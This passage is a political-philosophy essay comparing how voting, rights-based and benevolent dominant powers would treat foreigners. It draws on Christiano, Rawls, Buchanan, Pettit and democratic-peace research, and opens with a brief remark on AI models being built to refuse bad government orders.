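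A company could train its models to refuse certain tasks regardless of what the government's lawyers say. Anthropic's Claude had already refused some government tasks, and the D.C. Circuit counted this as a reason to treat the company as a security risk. Congress could protect such refusals by law, but the 2026 bills mostly leave the duty to refuse with commanders and operators.

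## Does the moral difference lie in procedures, rights or values?

Anyone who thinks a democracy would use overwhelming power better than a dictatorship has to decide whether the difference lies in procedures, rights or values. Someone designing a machine to refuse bad orders faces a similar choice. The machine could refuse any order that the proper authorities hadn't approved, that violated somebody's rights, or that decent people would find repugnant. Philosophers have defended versions of all three answers, but usually with a government's own citizens in mind.

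### An equal say for those who vote

Suppose a town votes to build a bridge, and a resident who voted against it refuses to pay his share. He may be right that the bridge is a waste of money. The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks he should normally pay anyway, for reasons he sets out in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives the argument in roughly these steps:

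1. Everyone's interests matter equally.
2. People are biased, and often mistaken about their own interests and other people's.
3. A society should therefore treat its members as equals in a way that they can see for themselves. Christiano calls this *public equality*.
4. When people disagree about how to shape the society they share, only an equal say for each of them achieves this.
5. Anyone who defies the result is claiming a greater right to decide than his fellow citizens have.

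Now suppose Congress votes to allow drone strikes in the part of Yemen where the mechanic lives. The argument gives Americans who opposed the strikes some reason to accept the result, because they had a say in it. The mechanic had none, and if he hides from the drones or warns his neighbours, he isn't claiming a greater right to decide than the Americans have, because they never offered him an equal one. The fourth step of the argument therefore fails for him, and a unanimous vote would have no more authority over him than a narrow one.

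Christiano thinks that a democracy loses some of its authority over a minority that loses every vote, because everyone can see that it treats the minority as inferior. An outsider is in a worse position, since he has no vote at all. If Americans don't owe the mechanic a vote because they don't share a society with him, then their elections don't give them authority over him either.

Public equality also limits what a majority may do to citizens. A legislature that takes away some citizens' right to vote destroys the basis of its own authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the limit on waging an unjust war, by contrast, as *external*, meaning that a citizen must weigh the wrong done to foreigners against her duty to obey. She may conclude that she should resist the war, but the legislature has not contradicted the principle that gives it authority over her. On this theory,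 as in much of American constitutional law, the strongest limits on a democracy protect its own members.

Perhaps outsiders should have a vote. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, argues that using a democratic method doesn't make a decision democratic unless the right group used it. *Who Should Decide* (2024) describes two main views about which group that is. One would include everyone the decision affects, and the other everyone it subjects to rule. The mechanic clearly belongs to the first group. He less clearly belongs to the second, because the United States is trying to kill him and doesn't claim to govern him. A country that had to give up its AI projects and follow the dominant power's rules, as Aschenbrenner proposes, would have a good claim to a vote on either view. But no democracy has given foreigners abroad a vote on its wars, and a dominant one would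 be under little pressure to do so.

John Stuart Mill's older defence of elections depends less on authority. He argued that governments pay attention to the interests of people who have political power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that African Americans obtained many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. This is good evidence that a vote protects the person who has it. But the United States had held competitive elections long before 1965, and those elections did far less for people whom the southern states kept from voting. Outsiders likewise have no vote in the dominant power's elections.

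### Rights without elections

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls imagined a country called Kazanistan. Only Muslims can hold high office there, and it has no liberal-style elections. But the government tolerates other religions, consults groups that represent everyone, answers their objections and doesn't attack its neighbours. Rawls thought that liberal democracies should accept such a country as an equal, though he considered it less just.

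Kazanistan qualifies partly because it respects a short list of human rights, including security and the means of subsistence, freedom from slavery and forced labour, some freedom of conscience, personal property and equal treatment of similar cases under the law. Rawls left the right to vote off the list, so a country without elections could pass his test. But he invented Kazanistan and stipulated its peaceful foreign policy. The example therefore shows that such a country is conceivable, but does not show that any powerful dictatorship would behave like it.

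Rawls also gave examples of democracies failing. He criticised the United States for helping to overthrow elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile, and he thought the fire-bombing of Japanese cities and the destruction of Hiroshima were grave wrongs. He blamed these coups on powerful economic interests and on governments that hid their actions from the public. If he was right, better procedures might have prevented the coups. But the example of the dictator's military base suggests that fully informed voters can also support a deal that harms foreigners.

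Allen Buchanan's *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004) sets a somewhat different test. A government may hold political power only if it does a credible job of protecting the basic human rights of the people it governs, and does so by means that respect those rights. It must also be democratic wherever the conditions for democracy exist. An unelected government could meet the requirements about rights anywhere, but it could pass the full test only where democracy isn't yet possible. Only the requirement about means helps the mechanic, because a government could protect its own citizens very well by violating his rights.

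In an earlier article, *The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention* (1999), Buchanan criticised the idea that a state is just an association for its citizens' benefit. On that view, a president who risked soldiers' lives to spare foreign civilians would be betraying the citizens he works for. Buchanan argued that individuals have duties to foreigners and may use their state to fulfil them. It would be strange if people could escape those duties by forming a state, since they can't escape their existing debts by forming a company.

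Rights give the mechanic a more direct claim than elections do, because he can hold them without belonging to the community that is attacking him. But somebody has to enforce those rights, and neither philosopher shows that an unelected ruler would let a judge do so when it went against the ruler's interests. Rawls's list of rights is also short, so a dominant power could respect all of it and still bully a small country into a very bad trade deal.

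### Beliefs that nobody has tested

A government may also spare outsiders because its leaders, officers and citizens think it wrong to harm them. This restraint can work where no voter or judge is watching, as Truman's did when he stopped the atomic bombing in August 1945. People who care about foreigners may refuse things that violate nobody's legal rights, such as the bad trade deal.

Beliefs can change quickly, however. On 1 September 1939, as Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt appealed to the governments at war not to bomb civilians in undefended cities. In March 1945, while he was still president, American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed about 100,000 people by common estimates. The United States had the same constitution on both dates. In 1939 it was not at war, so Americans could disapprove of such bombing without giving anything up.

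The survey experiments on bombing Iran suggest that this could happen again, since many Americans who say it is always wrong to attack civilians will choose to do it to save soldiers. Dominance would make such beliefs harder to judge. A state that wins every war easily seldom has to choose between its soldiers and foreign civilians, so its citizens could go for decades without learning how firmly they hold their principles, and outsiders would find out only when their own civilians were at risk.

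Laws can make a belief last longer, as the 2015 law on interrogation did with the disgust many people then felt at torture. Because beliefs and institutions mix in this way, it is hard for researchers to tell which restrains a government. In *Reassessing the Democratic Peace* (2018), Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell call the task "maddeningly difficult", because habits of compromise become formal institutions over time. They chose to measure the institutions.

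### Which parts of democracy work?

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2005), Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues separated five components of a standard democracy score. They compared each country's institutions in one year with how its government treated people five years later, using data from 1976 to 2001. They measured abuse on a scale from 1, where torture and political murder are very rare, to 5, where the government terrorises the whole population. They also allowed for war, population and the country's earlier record of abuse.

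Competition between political parties mattered most, but only at its highest level. The average abuse score was 1.6 at that level and between about 2.8 and 3.2 at the five lower levels. Limits on the executive were not enough without competition. Countries with the strongest limits but without full party competition averaged 2.77, while those with both averaged 1.51. Holding elections without either could even be accompanied by worse abuse.

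Part of this result may come from how party competition is measured. Two of the lower levels on the scale are called "repression" and "suppression", so a government that jails its opponents will tend to score badly on competition as well as on human rights. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also offer a plausible explanation. A president has little to gain from torturing his rivals' supporters if the rivals may soon be in power and able to do the same to his.

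On this explanation, party competition, the component of democracy that seems to protect people best at home, works through a threat of electoral defeat that foreigners can't make. Yemenis, for example, have no party that could win an American election. The study also measures only how governments treat people in their own countries, so it doesn't show that party competition protects people elsewhere.

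Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell (2020), in *Civil Society and the Democratic Peace*, did a similar analysis of conflict between states. They studied pairs of countries from 1900 to 2010 and looked for military disputes in which at least one person died. They compared three ways of holding a leader to account:

- *Electoral accountability*: voters can remove him.
- *Horizontal accountability*: legislatures, courts and other state institutions can check him.
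- *Social accountability*: unions, churches, campaign groups and other organisations can protest, publicise what he does and support his opponents.

Social accountability was the strongest and most consistent predictor of peace, and horizontal accountability also mattered. Elections had the weakest effect on their own, but a stronger one when combined with an active civil society. Hegre and colleagues suggest in the 2018 version that this is partly because leaders face elections only every few years, while courts and campaigners can challenge them at any time. In the Iran war, for example, voters had to wait eight months for an election.

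So party competition mattered most in the study of abuse at home, while elections mattered least in the study of conflict abroad. The studies measure different things, but the contrast makes sense because foreigners can't vote. The American Civil Liberties Union, however, can represent the survivors of a strike in Kabul without anyone's permission.

However, the peace that Hegre and colleagues found depends on civil society in both countries. In a rough calculation from their 2018 estimates, raising the stronger state's civil society score from 0 to 1, the maximum, cuts the odds of a deadly dispute by about 94 percent if the weaker state scores 0.8, but makes the odds about seven and a half times higher if the weaker state scores 0. Few real countries are that extreme, and the weaker state may have started some of these disputes. But the result gives no reason to think that activists in a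 dominant democracy would protect people living under a dictatorship.

The outcome is also a crude measure of harm. Like the war counts that Rummel criticised, it ignores how many people died. A drone strike that the local government secretly approved would normally not count, because it isn't a dispute between two states.

### Three imagined states

Suppose an outsider could choose which of three states would dominate the world. All three have the same weapons and AI, but one has only the procedures, another only the rights and the third only the values.

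In the *voting state*, elections are free and the legislature decides on every war. Foreigners have no rights there, and the voters don't care about them. The *rights state* has no elections. Its ruling council has given everyone on earth a right not to be killed without good evidence, and independent judges enforce it, although neither the council nor the public cares much about foreigners. The *kind state* has neither elections nor independent courts, but its rulers believe that a foreigner's life matters as much as a citizen's.

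| Situation | Voting state | Rights state | Kind state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrongly marks the mechanic as a fighter | Nobody has to check | A judge examines the evidence | Officials want to get it right, but nobody outside can correct them |
| Bombing a city would save 20,000 soldiers | Voters may demand it | The judges forbid it | The rulers refuse, unless the war changes their minds |
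| A dictator who tortures his opponents offers a cheap base | Accepts | Probably accepts, since it tortures nobody itself | Refuses |
| A cruel leader takes over | Voters remove him only if he harms *them* | Judges can stop him while officials obey them | Nothing stops him |

The voting state is the worst choice in most of these cases, though its voters would still refuse some wars to avoid losses of their own. The choice between the other two depends on how likely a cruel leader is to take over the kind state. Suppose the rights state kills 4,000 foreigners a decade, because judges make mistakes and the law permits many killings. The kind state kills 1,000 a decade, but would kill 100,000 under a cruel leader. The kind state is then the better choice only if the chance of such a leader taking over is below about 3 percent a decade. These numbers are invented, but the threshold will be low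 whenever the worst case is very bad, and few dictatorships have chosen successors well enough to meet it.

The rights state also has a weakness, because its council could stop obeying the judges. Hegre and colleagues mention an *insurance argument* for why real governments accept independent courts. A party that expects to lose power wants judges who will protect it from the next government. A council that never expects to lose power has no such reason, and in the 2005 study, countries that had strong limits on the executive but lacked full party competition had a mediocre record. The outsider should therefore choose the rights state if its courts will last. He should also want it to hold competitive elections, even though he will never vote in them, so that the council has a reason to keep the courts independent.

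### Power that nobody can check

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the outsider's choice of state leaves a serious wrong in place. In *Republicanism* (1997), he describes a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Pettit argues that the slave is still not free, because the master could change his mind at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. He calls this *domination*, and he applied the idea to relations between countries in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010).

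Domination can change people's behaviour even if the powerful side does nothing to pressure them. Suppose the kind state's drones kill 12 people by mistake in a small country, and that country's foreign minister wants to complain publicly. The kind state has never punished anyone for complaining, but it supplies the country's medicines and runs the AI in its hospitals, so she decides to stay quiet. A researcher who counted threats and sanctions would find none, and so would miss the kind state's influence on her decision.

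On Pettit's view, the kind state dominates outsiders just as completely as a cruel one would. The voting state does too, because outsiders, unlike its voters, have no control over the government. The rights state dominates them less, because a foreigner can take it to court and win. But that protection still depends partly on the goodwill of the council, which granted the right and could take it away.

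An obvious reply is that the slave would much rather have a kind master than a cruel one. If one dominant power would kill 1,000 people and another 100,000, the difference is 99,000 lives, and it would be callous to tell those people they are equally unfree either way. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer go further, arguing that freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so a master who will almost certainly leave you alone takes away little of your freedom.

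Pettit can accept that the kind master is better, since he claims only that kindness doesn't make the slave free. The reply is therefore convincing if some state will dominate anyway and the only question is which. Pettit's argument is stronger if dominance is avoidable, because then a well-behaved dominant power has to be compared with a world in which nobody has that much power. That world might be freer, but it could also be more dangerous, since rivals with powerful AI might fight each other.

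It may also be possible to reduce domination without removing the imbalance of power. Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed in 2004 that a state wanting to attack another to prevent a future threat should first present its evidence to other countries. After the attack, an impartial body would judge whether it had been justified, and the state would face penalties if it hadn't been. The people under attack would still have no vote, but someone outside the attacking state could hold it to account. A dominant power could agree to this but withdraw the first time a judgment went against it, and no other country would be strong enough to enforce the penalties.
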